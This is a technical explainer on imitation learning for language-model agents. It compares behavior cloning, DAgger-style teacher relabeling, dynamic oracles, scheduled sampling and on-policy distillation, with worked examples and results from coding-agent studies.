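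For each of these labels, the teacher has to finish a whole run to produce one number about one action, while DAgger gets a target action for every state in the run. Trying actions at random also becomes impractical when there are many of them. The bound for one version of the algorithm that does this contains a factor of √|A|, where |A| is the number of possible actions. An agent that can type any shell command has so many possible actions that the bound is too loose to be of much use.

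The labels can also mislead a student that is much weaker than its teacher. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same destination, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safer one. The teacher can drive the ridge, so its cost-to-go makes the short road look better. A student that can't drive the ridge will learn to take it and eventually fall, even if it could have managed the long road. The original SEARN avoids this by letting the current student finish the run, but that student's ability then limits the quality of the labels.

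### When behavior cloning avoids the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given and assumes the worst about everything else. Counting complete demonstrations gives a more favorable result for behavior cloning, under these conditions:

- The teacher always takes the same action in the same state.
- The set of policies the student could learn, Π, includes an exact copy of the teacher. This condition is called realizability.
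- Training minimizes log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over the demonstrated actions, which is also the standard loss for training language models.
- The total reward of a run varies by at most R.

The log loss summed over one demonstration is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student would choose every demonstrated action. An exact copy of the teacher gives each demonstration probability 1, so its loss is zero. If training finds this minimum, the student also reproduces all n demonstrations perfectly.

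A policy that often leaves the teacher's route is unlikely to pass this test. If it departs in more than a fraction p of its own runs, the chance that it reproduces n independent demonstrations perfectly is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−pn). With |Π| policies to choose from, the chance that any such policy passes is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for p shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained student departs in at most ln(|Π|/δ)/n of its runs. Each departure can lose at most R, so

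expected loss of reward ≤ R · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

This bound does not depend on the length of the run. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the student departs in at most 1.7% of its runs, whether they have five steps or 500. If an outcome check gives a reward of 0 or 1, R is 1 and the success rate falls by at most 1.7 percentage points. If each step earns its own reward of up to 1, R is T and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

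This is consistent with the quadratic bound. A longer demonstration contains more labels, so a student that reproduces 1,000 long runs must have a lower error rate per step than one that reproduces 1,000 short ones. The quadratic bound doesn't account for this because it holds ε fixed as T grows. The second bound assumes that the student uses one policy for the whole run. If it learned a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| would grow with T. The guarantee is also weaker for a teacher that varies its actions, because the error then shrinks only as 1/√n.

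Under these conditions, asking the teacher about the student's own states can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. Suppose one request in 1,000 requires an unusual action at every step, and that action can't be inferred from the rest of the task. There's a 61% chance that no such request arrives in the first 500 runs. Running the student instead of the teacher doesn't make one arrive sooner, so a student trained by either method would fail at every step of the first one. This is true even if each wrong action does no harm beyond its own step, which is the easiest case for DAgger.

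Interaction keeps its advantage mainly when the student can't copy the teacher. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this is common in practice, often because the two observe different things. At an intersection, a human driver can read hand gestures that a self-driving car doesn't recognize, and researchers often train walking robots to imitate a program that uses information available only in simulation. A shop agent that works from screenshots is in the same position if its teacher can query the order database. Such a student will make some mistakes however many demonstrations it gets. Its performance then depends on which mistakes it makes and what it does next, and clean demonstrations contain no examples of either.

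The driving experiment looks like a case of this kind. Under the conditions above, the student's loss should have fallen in proportion to the number of demonstrations, but additional laps made no difference. The student steered using a weighted sum of pixel colors, which probably can't reproduce a human's steering exactly, and it was trained on squared error instead of log loss. A large language model is far more flexible than a linear controller, but a small model learning from a much stronger one may still be unable to copy all of the stronger model's choices.

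### Drift in coding agents

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far cloned coding agents move away from their teacher. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, already trained on its runs. The researchers randomly picked 10 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith, the collection that also supplied the students' training tasks. Each model attempted every task repeatedly, for a total of 50 rollouts, with very little randomness in its choice of words.

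At each turn, a separate language model converted the whole history so far, including the agent's thoughts and commands, into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The researchers formed groups of 10 embeddings from the same model and turn, and fitted a Gaussian, or bell-shaped distribution, to each group. They then computed the Fréchet distance between student and teacher groups, which in its usual squared form is

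‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where μ is a group's average and Σ describes its spread. The distance is zero if the two groups have the same average and the same spread.

For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, then rose steeply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. As a check, the researchers compared random groups of the teacher's own runs with each other, and that distance stayed very low. KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, showed a similar trend. So the students' histories differ from the teacher's by more than chance variation between runs, even after behavior cloning on tasks of the same kind.

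We can't tell from the distance whether the difference did any harm. An agent moves away from the teacher's histories if it edits the wrong file, but also if it finds the bug by another equally good route, like the search in Run A. Even a habit of phrasing thoughts differently would add to the distance, because every earlier thought stays in the history. A student could therefore drift steadily without making more mistakes per turn. A harmful mistake can also add almost no distance. If the shop's order page looks the same whether or not Reorder has placed a second order, the histories in the two cases are nearly identical, and so are their embeddings.

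The late part of the curve is harder to interpret because runs end at different turns. Measurements at turn 40 or 50 describe only the longer runs, which may be the ones going badly. Each fitted Gaussian is also a crude summary, since a group of 10 embeddings can vary in at most nine independent directions out of 4,096. Comparing groups of the teacher's runs shows that this crudeness alone doesn't produce a large distance, but doesn't show which differences the Gaussians miss.

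Testing for compounding errors would require measuring the students' mistakes as well as their position. A researcher could stop a student at turn 20, have it continue once from its own history and once from the teacher's, repeat this many times, and compare the success rates. A lower rate from its own history would show that the drift had reduced its chance of success, although some of the drop could come from damage to the code that even the teacher couldn't repair. Having the teacher continue from the same two histories would show how much of the drop came from that damage.

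Lauffer and colleagues report one kind of failure that resembles Mario stuck against an obstacle. They asked GPT-5 to classify the failed runs of a 32-billion-parameter student cloned from 2,000 of the teacher's runs. About 21% of the failures ended without a submitted patch, and GPT-5 attributed 58% of those to the agent being stuck in a loop. In one transcript, a student spent 29 turns looking for a bug in a program that checks configuration files. It repeatedly read the same two source files from the beginning, and each reading added another example of rereading to the history it used to choose its next action.

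## Can the right next step be computed?

DAgger needs a teacher that can label any state the student reaches. In some tasks a program can do this exactly, as the planner did for Mario. The best-understood programs of this kind are for parsing and spelling, and they show what an agent's environment would have to provide.

### Static and dynamic oracles

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on, its head. In "He wrote her a letter.", "wrote" is the head of "He", "her", "letter" and the full stop, and "letter" is the head of "a". Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, studied parsers that read from left to right and keep a stack of words that may still need links. The parser has four actions:

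- Shift puts the next word on the stack.
- Right-arc makes the top word on the stack the head of the next word, then puts the next word on the stack.
- Left-arc makes the next word the head of the top word, then removes the top word.
- Reduce removes the top word if it already has a head.

Parsing researchers use the term oracle for a program that derives the correct actions from an annotated sentence. A static oracle gives one sequence of actions that produces the annotated tree, much like the shop recording. Its rules return an action in any state, but that action is only guaranteed to be right on the one sequence. A dynamic oracle returns every action that still allows the best remaining parse. It gives each action a cost:

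cost(a) = fewest missing links achievable after a − fewest missing links achievable before a

The labels are the actions with a cost of zero, and every state has at least one.

Suppose the parser shifts "her" onto the stack when it should have linked it to "wrote". No later action can create that link. The parser then correctly links "a" to "letter", and must choose an action for "letter" while "her" is on top of "wrote" in the stack.

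| Action | Correct links it rules out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shift "letter" (the static oracle's choice) | wrote → letter | 1 |
| Right-arc, making "her" the head of "letter" | wrote → letter | 1 |
| Left-arc, making "letter" the head of "her" | None that was still possible | 0 |
| Reduce | Not allowed, since "her" has no head | – |

Following the static oracle to the end after the mistake produces a parse with three links missing. The best action is left-arc, even though it adds a link that isn't in the correct tree. It removes "her" from the stack, so "wrote" can still be linked to "letter" and the full stop, and only one link is missing from the final parse.

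The program can find an action's cost by counting the correct links that the action rules out, without searching through parses. This works because, in this type of parser, a tree without crossing links remains possible as long as each of its links is possible individually.

Goldberg and Nivre trained parsers with a simplified, continuous form of DAgger. From the third of 15 passes through the data, the parser followed its own predicted action 90% of the time, even when that action was wrong. They measured the percentage of words with the right head and link type. Over ten languages, accepting every zero-cost action while keeping the parser on correct routes raised the average by only 0.1 points over a static oracle. Letting the parser continue from its own mistakes raised it by 1.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from labels in states the static oracle didn't cover. Greek improved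 most, from 70.9% to 73.8%, while Hungarian and Turkish barely changed.

Later neural parsers gained less from dynamic oracles at first, because they made too few mistakes in training. In *Span-Based Constituency Parsing with a Structure-Label System and Provably Optimal Dynamic Oracles* (2016), static and dynamic oracles gave the same accuracy, 91.38, until the parser sampled its actions from its own probabilities during training. *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016) reports that its parser fit the training sentences well after one pass, so training forced a wrong action 10% of the time when its score was close to the right action's.

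Each parser design also needs its own oracle. Finding one for arc-standard, another common design, was an open problem until Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta (2014) solved it in *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing*. Their oracle would have made training several times longer, so *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* (2016) switched to a similar design with a faster oracle.

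### The best way to finish a misspelt word

Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, compute labels for a student that writes text one character at a time. They judge the finished text by its edit distance from the reference, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For anything the student has written so far, their method finds every next character that still allows the lowest possible final distance.

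Suppose the student is typing the street name LANE and leaves out the A. Each row of the table compares what the student has typed with every prefix of LANE.

| Written so far | Nothing | L | LA | LAN | LANE | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | L |
| L | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | A |
| LN | 2 | **1** | **1** | **1** | 2 | A, N or E |
| LNE | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** | End of word |

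Each column has a prefix of LANE at the top. The label is the letter of LANE that comes after the prefix for the column with the lowest number in the row. After LN, three columns tie, so the student can finish with LNANE, LNNE or LNE, each one edit away from LANE.

This works because the lowest number in the row is the smallest final distance the student can still reach. The distance can't be lower, because turning the finished word into LANE includes turning the letters written so far into some beginning of LANE. The student can always reach that number by copying the rest of LANE from one of the lowest columns, which adds no edits. Any other next letter adds exactly one edit to the smallest reachable distance.

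Training gives equal probability to each of the best next characters. The student writes all of the text it trains on, from the first step, without earlier training on correct transcripts. Filling in the table takes little time, but generating the text makes a simple implementation up to 20% slower per step.

The method doesn't carry over directly to an agent's actions. In Run B, after the agent presses Reorder, the same table built from action names would give Edit and "type the address" as the best next actions, but neither is available while the reorder form is open. The right action, Back, can never be a label because it isn't in the recording. Edit distance works for spelling because any letter can follow any other, whereas each action an agent takes changes which actions are possible next.

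### Scheduled sampling and its misaligned labels

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) also lets the student continue from its own output, but doesn't compute new labels. Before each word, a weighted coin flip determines whether the student sees the recorded previous word or the one it generated. The chance of seeing the recorded word starts near 1 and falls during training. The target is always the recorded word at that position, even if the student's earlier words were different.

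*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) shows the problem with the sentence "I took a long walk". If the student has written "I took a walk", the fifth recorded word is "walk", so training teaches it to write "I took a walk walk". Edit distance between words wouldn't rule this out, since "I took a walk walk" is one substitution from the recorded sentence and "I took a walk" is one deletion from it. In the spelling example, though, the recorded target is wrong by edit distance too. After LNE, the target is E, the fourth letter of LANE, but LNEE is two edits from LANE and LNE is only one.

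Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argues that scheduled sampling wouldn't reach the right answer even with unlimited data. Suppose half of the recorded addresses are "Mill Lane" and half are "Park Road", and nothing in the input indicates which is wanted. If the student always continues from its own first word, that word is unrelated to the recording that supplies the target. After "Mill", the target is "Lane" half the time and "Road" half the time. The student then minimizes its training loss by ignoring the first word, so half of the addresses it writes are "Mill Road" or "Park Lane". If a fair coin decides whether the student continues from its own first word or the recorded one, a quarter of the addresses are still mismatched. In general, as the student sees less of the recorded text, the solution with the lowest training loss moves towards predicting each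 word from its position alone.

In practice, scheduled sampling raised an image-captioning model's score from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions, and helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning competition. But using random words instead of the student's own also raised the score, to 29.2, so part of the gain may come from the noise. When the student always saw its own words, the score fell to 11.2. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling may have succeeded because training stopped before reaching the solution he describes.

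His objection is weaker in speech recognition, because the audio largely determines what the student should write. Misalignment is still a problem there, and Sabour and colleagues measured it on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Text the student continues from | Target | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded transcript | Recorded next character | 3.6% | 10.6% |
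| Recorded at first, rising to 55% its own | Recorded next character | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| Always its own | Recorded next character | 12.1% | 35.6% |
| Always its own | One of the best continuations | 3.3% | 10.2% |
| Always its own | All of the best continuations | 3.1% | 9.3% |

The third and last rows both train the student entirely on its own output. Changing the targets cuts the word error rate from 35.6% to 9.3%, strong evidence that visiting off-reference states helps only if the labels fit those states. Including every good continuation also helps, though much less. On a larger collection of audiobooks, the word error rate on clear speech was 5.7% with ordinary training and 4.5% with the full method.

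### Planners as teachers for agents

For an agent, the equivalent of the distance table is the number of steps left to the goal. If a program knows the state that each action leads to, next(s, a), it can calculate

d(s) = 0 if s meets the goal, and otherwise 1 + the lowest d(next(s, a)) over all actions a

Suppose a developer builds a simulated version of the shop, and the goal is for the original order, and no other order, to have the new address. Let d be the smallest number of actions needed to reach the goal from state s. The labels in s are all the actions that reduce d by one.

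| State | Steps left | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Start page | 5 | Open the order list, or search for the order |
| Search results | 4 | Open the order |
| Order page, one order | 3 | Edit |
| Reorder form | 4 | Back |
| Order page, permanent second order | Goal unreachable | None |

The planner accepts Run A's search because it takes no longer than the recorded route. It also labels the form with Back, which the edit-distance table couldn't do.

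Researchers have built planners like this for grid worlds. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) has 19 levels in which an agent follows instructions such as "open the yellow door". A hand-written bot can suggest an action in any state of any level. It keeps a stack of subgoals, so if it meets a locked door, it can set its task aside, find the key and resume. It uses a shortest-path search to move.

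The researchers started with 1,024 of the bot's demonstrations and repeatedly added more for missions on which the student failed. On the easiest level they tested, the student needed between 1,710 and 1,880 demonstrations to reach 99% success, compared with at least 8,430 without this selection. But each added demonstration covered a whole mission, so the result shows that choosing the right missions helps, and doesn't test labels given after a student's mistake. Students also needed fewer demonstrations when a trained agent with a similar neural network provided them, so a planner's efficient route may not be the easiest to imitate.

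*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani et al., 2025) extends the bot to see the whole grid and uses it to score language models' plans. If the bot needs M subgoals to solve a mission from scratch and has to add N to the model's plan to reach the goal, the plan scores (M − N)/M, with a minimum of 0. For example, if the bot needs eight subgoals from scratch and has to add two to the plan, the plan scores 0.75. The bot solves every mission in the benchmark, but models occasionally find shorter routes, so its actions aren't always the best. The paper also describes Embodied Agent Interface, an earlier benchmark in which a search-based planner turns a model's subgoals into actions in two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR.

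Solvers for websites are usually scripts. *WorkArena* (2024) has 33 kinds of task on ServiceNow, a business software platform, with 19,912 variations. According to *WorkArena++* (2024), each task comes with a human-written program that completes it in a browser and a separate check of the result. Such a script can produce a reference trajectory on demand, but it is a static oracle unless its developers wrote rules for handling mistakes. *TeleTune* (2026) uses runs of these scripts to improve an agent's written instructions. A language model is given the agent's wrong predictions beside the correct next actions, and can add up to eight reference runs as examples.

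A newer approach generates the website along with its rules. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) builds synthetic sites, checks and repairs them, and rewards agents for verified progress in each site's underlying records. This provides scores at many steps, but not target actions.

### What a solver needs

A solver has to know what every action does, including its effects on records the agent can't see. Outsiders can't inspect an open website's server or return it to an earlier state. *WebSynthesis* (2025) reports that even test copies of websites often respond inconsistently. It trains a model to simulate web pages and searches for routes in the simulation, so the resulting labels are only as accurate as the simulation. Few websites come with a full list of their rules, and language models make mistakes predicting the results of actions even when they have one. Malek and colleagues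 gave models all the rules of a grid world in the prompt and asked them to predict where an agent would end up. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 92.1% of the time overall, but only 77% after 26 or more actions.

The solver also needs a goal that a program can check, preferably one with degrees of success. A parser's dynamic oracle can still rank actions when the correct tree is out of reach, because some of the trees it can still reach are missing fewer correct links than others. If the shop's check only passes or fails, it gives the same result for every action once there is a second order that can't be undone. To label the next step in that case, the developer would have to specify, for example, that telling the customer about the order is better than saying nothing.

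Finally, the search has to be feasible. Counting links and filling in a distance table are quick, but Ranzato and colleagues note that finding the best next word is generally intractable when generating text. The search is also hard in code repositories. A developer can copy a repository, run any command in the copy and test the result, which largely meets the first two requirements. But an agent can type any command or edit, and the tests may keep failing until the fix is nearly complete. With only 100 sensible options per turn and a fix 20 turns away, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences to consider. A program with the reference patch could avoid the search from any state by restoring the original files and applying the patch, but its labels would depend on an answer the student has never seen.

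## Does teacher relabeling work for language-model agents?

A teacher model can label states for which nobody could write a solver. Li, Qiang and colleagues tested this on bug fixing by adapting DAgger to coding agents. Their student models fixed more bugs than students trained on the teacher's own runs or by on-policy distillation, another way of learning from a teacher. But the margins are small, and the methods differ in several ways.

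### How a round works

The students were two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model built for coding. The training tasks were 2,338 real GitHub issues from a collection called SWE-Gym, each with a repository and tests. Training ran for five rounds:

1. Start a run on each of 512 tasks.
2. At every turn, let the teacher act with probability β and the student otherwise, as in DAgger.
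3. Ask the teacher for its own response at every state the run visits.
4. Discard runs that end without a valid patch.
5. Train the student on the teacher's responses for three passes through the batch.

The loss is cross-entropy, the same log loss as in behavior cloning, summed over the tokens of the teacher's response. Every response has a weight of 1.

In the first round β is 1, so the teacher takes every turn. β drops to 0.8 in the second round and stays at 0.6 for the other three. The student never takes more than about 40% of the turns, and the chance that it takes any given five in a row is 1%. Training covers what follows one or two student mistakes much better than what follows a long series of them, which a deployed student may well make. The original DAgger's proof requires the average β to go to zero. The original also retrains its student on the data from all rounds, while these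 students trained on one fresh batch at a time.

In a second version, the student acts for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the teacher finishes the run. Li, Qiang and colleagues call this version AggreVaTe-style, but its labels are still the teacher's actions, not costs.

### Two labels for the same mistake

In on-policy distillation, the student takes every turn and the teacher writes nothing. The teacher reads the student's response and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each token itself. Each token's label is the log ratio

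log π_T(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where π_T is the teacher's probability and π is the student's. Training makes tokens with a positive label more likely and tokens with a negative label less likely. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's choices are from the teacher's:

D(π ‖ π_T) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log [π(a | s) / π_T(a | s)]

Suppose the shop's student is on the order page and gives Reorder a much higher probability than any other action. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each action is a single token. For relabeling, assume that the teacher answers with Edit. The last two columns of the table give the average direction and size of the first update to each action's score, which the model converts into a probability.

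| Action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log ratio | Update from distillation | Update from relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder | 0.6 | 0.02 | −3.4 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Back | 0.399 | 0.03 | −2.6 | +0.19 | −0.40 |
| Edit | 0.001 | 0.95 | +6.9 | +0.01 | +1.00 |

If the student presses Reorder, distillation gives that action a label of −3.4, which discourages Reorder but doesn't show which action is better. Edit would get a large positive label, but the student tries it only once in a thousand visits. Calculating the divergence over all three actions wouldn't help, because the formula weights each action by the student's own probability. The first update moves probability from Reorder to Back, which is also wrong, whereas relabeling immediately raises the probability of Edit.

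This is an extreme case. If the student gave Edit a probability of 0.3 and Back 0.1, distillation would raise Edit's score by 0.89 and relabeling by 0.70. Relabeling has a clear advantage only when the student gives the right action a very low probability.

### Results on bug fixing

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues with tests that people have checked. The researchers couldn't build 34 of the tasks, so they used the other 466. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

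| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results (GRPO) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Relabeling, with the teacher finishing the run | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Relabeling, with turns mixed throughout | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The GRPO students trained on only 293 tasks, so their low scores reveal little about how reinforcement learning would compare on equal terms.

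Relabeling with mixed turns solved 18 more tasks than distillation at 4B (127 against 109) and 17 more at 8B (139 against 122). If the two methods' results were independent, each difference would have a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the gaps of 3.9 and 3.6 points are only about 1.3 standard errors. A test that paired the results task by task might be more sensitive, and the improvement at both student sizes is some further evidence for relabeling. The evidence that relabeling beats fine-tuning at 8B is stronger, with a gap of 6.4 points, or just over two standard errors. On 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks, relabeling solved 17 at 4B and 19 at 8B, distillation solved 16 at both sizes, and fine-tuning solved 15 at 4B and 12 at 8B.

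These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test tasks. The results table has one score per method, with no measure of how much it would vary if the researchers repeated training with different random seeds.

The table doesn't include the teacher's own score either, but the teacher solved 29% of the training tasks. It attempted all 2,338, and the researchers kept the 684 runs that passed the tests as fine-tuning data. The best student solved 19% of the held-out tasks from the same collection, so it probably still trails its teacher by a wide margin.

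The amount of training data also differs, with 684 runs for fine-tuning and up to 2,560 for relabeling. When the amount of data was matched for the 4B student, relabeling reached 26% on a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%. So extra data probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Another weakness of the comparison with distillation is that the two methods differed in both the runs and the training signal. Relabeling used mixed runs and the teacher's actions, while distillation used the student's own runs and log ratios, so either difference could have produced the gain. Relabeling the student's runs and distilling on mixed runs would show which difference mattered.

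Li, Qiang and colleagues also used reverse KL to measure how closely the 4B students agreed with the teacher at states the students reached on their own in 100 SWE-Gym tasks. With fine-tuning, the reverse KL fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With either version of relabeling, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This fits the theory of covariate shift.

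The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the failures. It attributed 44.3% of the distilled student's runs that ended without a patch to repetitive loops, compared with 22.7% for the student trained by relabeling with mixed turns. But these students had only about seven and ten such runs, so the percentages represent roughly three loops and two. Failed patches allow a better comparison because each method produced over 300. Syntax or runtime errors accounted for 20.3% of them after fine-tuning, 17.6% after distillation and 15.9% after relabeling.

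### The cost of asking at every turn

The teacher has to write a response at every turn, even when the environment executes the student's response. The students' runs usually ended within about 40 turns. Five rounds of 512 runs would require about 100,000 teacher responses at 40 turns per run, and up to 256,000 at the limit of 100 turns. Fine-tuning needs teacher responses too, but a developer can reuse the same runs for any number of students, whereas relabeled states come from one student at one stage of its training.

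Switching between models also wastes computation. A model server normally stores intermediate results for text it has processed, so it only has to process the new tokens each turn. Student and teacher can't share these results. When the student acts, the teacher must process the student's response, and the results stored for the teacher's own unexecuted response are useless. If the server also drops the stored results for earlier turns, it must reprocess the whole history each turn. A 40-turn run with 1,000 new tokens per turn contains 40,000 tokens, but the server would process 820,000.

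Distillation takes less computation from the teacher than relabeling, because the teacher can score a finished run in one pass without generating text. But it requires the teacher's probabilities for the exact tokens the student produced. A developer can't get these from a service that returns only text, and they are hard to compare if the two models divide text into tokens differently. Relabeling needs only the teacher's text, so it works in both cases.

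Both methods need fresh runs from the student. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) compares training on text begun by the student with training on text begun by the teacher, mostly on mathematics. In matched comparisons, using the student's openings raised average accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and by 3.55 points when the training texts were 4,096 tokens long. But a developer can store and reuse the teacher's openings and token probabilities, which could make them the better choice for the same amount of computation.

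In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the student reads a recorded history from one of the teacher's runs and writes a single turn. The teacher scores that turn, and the environment never executes it. Training favors early turns, with more than three quarters of it on the first three. On mathematics problems with a Python tool, a 4B student averaged 46.1% after fine-tuning, 55.1% after ordinary on-policy distillation and 57.2% after prefix replay. Each replay run took at most a quarter as long as ordinary distillation.

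This student never trained on the consequences of its own earlier turns, so most of distillation's advantage over fine-tuning in this experiment must have come from something else, such as scoring what the student wrote. The result may not carry over from calculations in Python to tasks where a mistake, like the second order in the shop, does lasting damage.

### Weak students and misled teachers

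An untrained student can waste much of the first round. Before training, Li, Qiang and colleagues' 4B student submitted a patch in 52% of its test runs. If it did about as badly on the training tasks, distillation would have lost nearly half of its first batch, because the researchers discarded runs without a valid patch. Early in training, distillation scored 13% on the 100-task subset, while relabeling with mixed turns scored 20% with the same amount of data. When the teacher takes most of the early turns, even a weak student's run is likely to reach the later stages of a task.

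Weak students also create strange states, where the teacher itself may be unreliable. Liao and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on the difference between the ideal training loss and the one actually used:

difference ≤ Σₜ [2B · TV(dₜ, ρₜ) + average of εₜ over ρₜ]

Here dₜ is the distribution of histories the student reaches at turn t, ρₜ is the distribution it trains on, and TV is the distance between them, from 0 to 1. B is the largest possible loss, and εₜ is the error from using the teacher's answer in place of an ideal one. If the student takes every turn in training, the first term disappears, but the second can grow. Having the teacher take every turn is likely to make its answers better, but the student then trains on histories that aren't its own.

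The size of the second term depends on how well the teacher can continue a student's partial work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Meet Students Where They Are*, using five sets of competition mathematics problems. They cut off a student's attempt partway, had a teacher finish it, and checked the final answer. They then trained each teacher to complete such attempts, rewarding correct answers, and repeated the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

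| Share of the student's attempt the teacher had to continue | Qwen3-4B | The same after training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | The same after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| 50% | 28.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 43.4 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 47.7 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

A wrong line of algebra doesn't change the problem, so the teacher could always have started again, but Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy after reading half of the student's attempt. The researchers point out that they didn't test teachers on their own unfinished attempts, so some of the drop may come from the extra text rather than the student's mistakes. Training recovered 21 points when the teacher had read half of the attempt, so much of the drop was avoidable.

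The trained teachers also produced better students. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the distilled student's average score rose from 31.5% to 35.3%, even though the teacher had become worse at solving problems from scratch. A teacher's own test score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its labels.

Other tests on mathematics found similar declines. In *O²PD* (2026), a teacher that solved 85.8% of problems alone did progressively worse as it continued from longer portions of a weaker model's attempts. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a marked decline when the student's attempt was heading for a wrong answer. It proposes training on the whole of a successful attempt but only the beginning of a failed one. For an agent, this would remove many of the labels that relabeling is meant to supply. Relying on the teacher's confidence may not work either, since *A Survey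 of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence didn't consistently predict reliability in tests on code and mathematics.

For agents, the student's reasoning may cause more trouble than the state of the environment. *State-OPD* (2026) tests this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by restoring situations that a student had reached and having a larger model, Qwen3-32B, take over. The teacher saw either the student's full history or the same actions and observations without the student's reasoning. For states reached by a 4B student, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 points early in a run and 20.3 points late in a run. The environment was in the same state either way, so the student's reasoning must have misled the teacher.

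In the shop, a student that opens the reorder form might write, "The customer can change the address by ordering again." A teacher that reads this could accept the plan and label the step Submit. It would be more likely to choose Back if it didn't see that sentence. A developer who relabels an agent's runs could easily hide the student's reasoning from the teacher, although the coding results don't show whether this would help.

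The same experiments give reason to doubt reverse KL as a measure of progress. With the full history, the divergence between student and teacher shrank as the run went on, even though the teacher's guidance was getting worse. When the researchers removed the student's reasoning from the history, the divergence grew. Low divergence in the coding study could therefore mean either that the student had learned from the teacher or that the student's reasoning had drawn the teacher toward the student's mistakes. The higher success rates favor the first explanation.

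A correct label can also be unhelpful, as with the driver who can't follow the teacher along the narrow ridge. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) argues that, for language-model agents, a teacher's action helps only if the student can finish the task from the state it leads to. Its proposed method gives the teacher's guidance more weight at turns where the teacher's action improves the student's final result.

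### Tests outside coding

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, also mixed student and teacher turns, using ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The teacher's share of the turns fell from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training. On the student's turns, the label was a score based on the teacher's probabilities, as in distillation, so the study tests whether mixing turns helps but does not test relabeling.

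Mixing raised the average success rate from 11.3% to 15.0% for a 0.6B student, from 16.1% to 19.9% for a 1.7B student and from 21.1% to 25.4% for a 4B student. The teacher averaged 27.7%. In further tests with the 1.7B student, fixing the teacher's share at 25%, 50% or 75% gave success rates of 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, no better than ordinary distillation. This seems to conflict with the coding study, where the teacher always took at least 60% of the turns. The difference in labels may explain the conflict, since the coding student learned from a teacher action at every turn.

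*State-OPD* reran the mixed-turn method on the same three environments with a different teacher. The method scored 20.4% with a 1.7B student, compared with 18.9% for ordinary distillation, but 25.2% with a 4B student, compared with 26.1%. The paper used one random seed, so differences of this size could be chance. Its own method, which hides the student's earlier reasoning from the teacher and samples extra responses where the student is uncertain, reached 20.8% and 31.7%. The 4B improvement is much larger, but it combines the effects of two changes.

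Mixed runs also require a way to learn from the turns the teacher wrote. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation*, point out that the usual distillation loss is an average over the student's tokens, so applying it to the teacher's tokens gives the wrong average. They correct this by multiplying each teacher token's loss by π/π_T, and report better results than earlier distillation methods in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and tasks that combine reasoning with tools. But the correction gives little weight to anything the student would rarely do. In the shop example, if the teacher takes over and presses Edit, the weight is 0.001/0.95, or about a thousandth, whereas relabeling would give the same action a weight of 1.

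## How long should the teacher stay in control?

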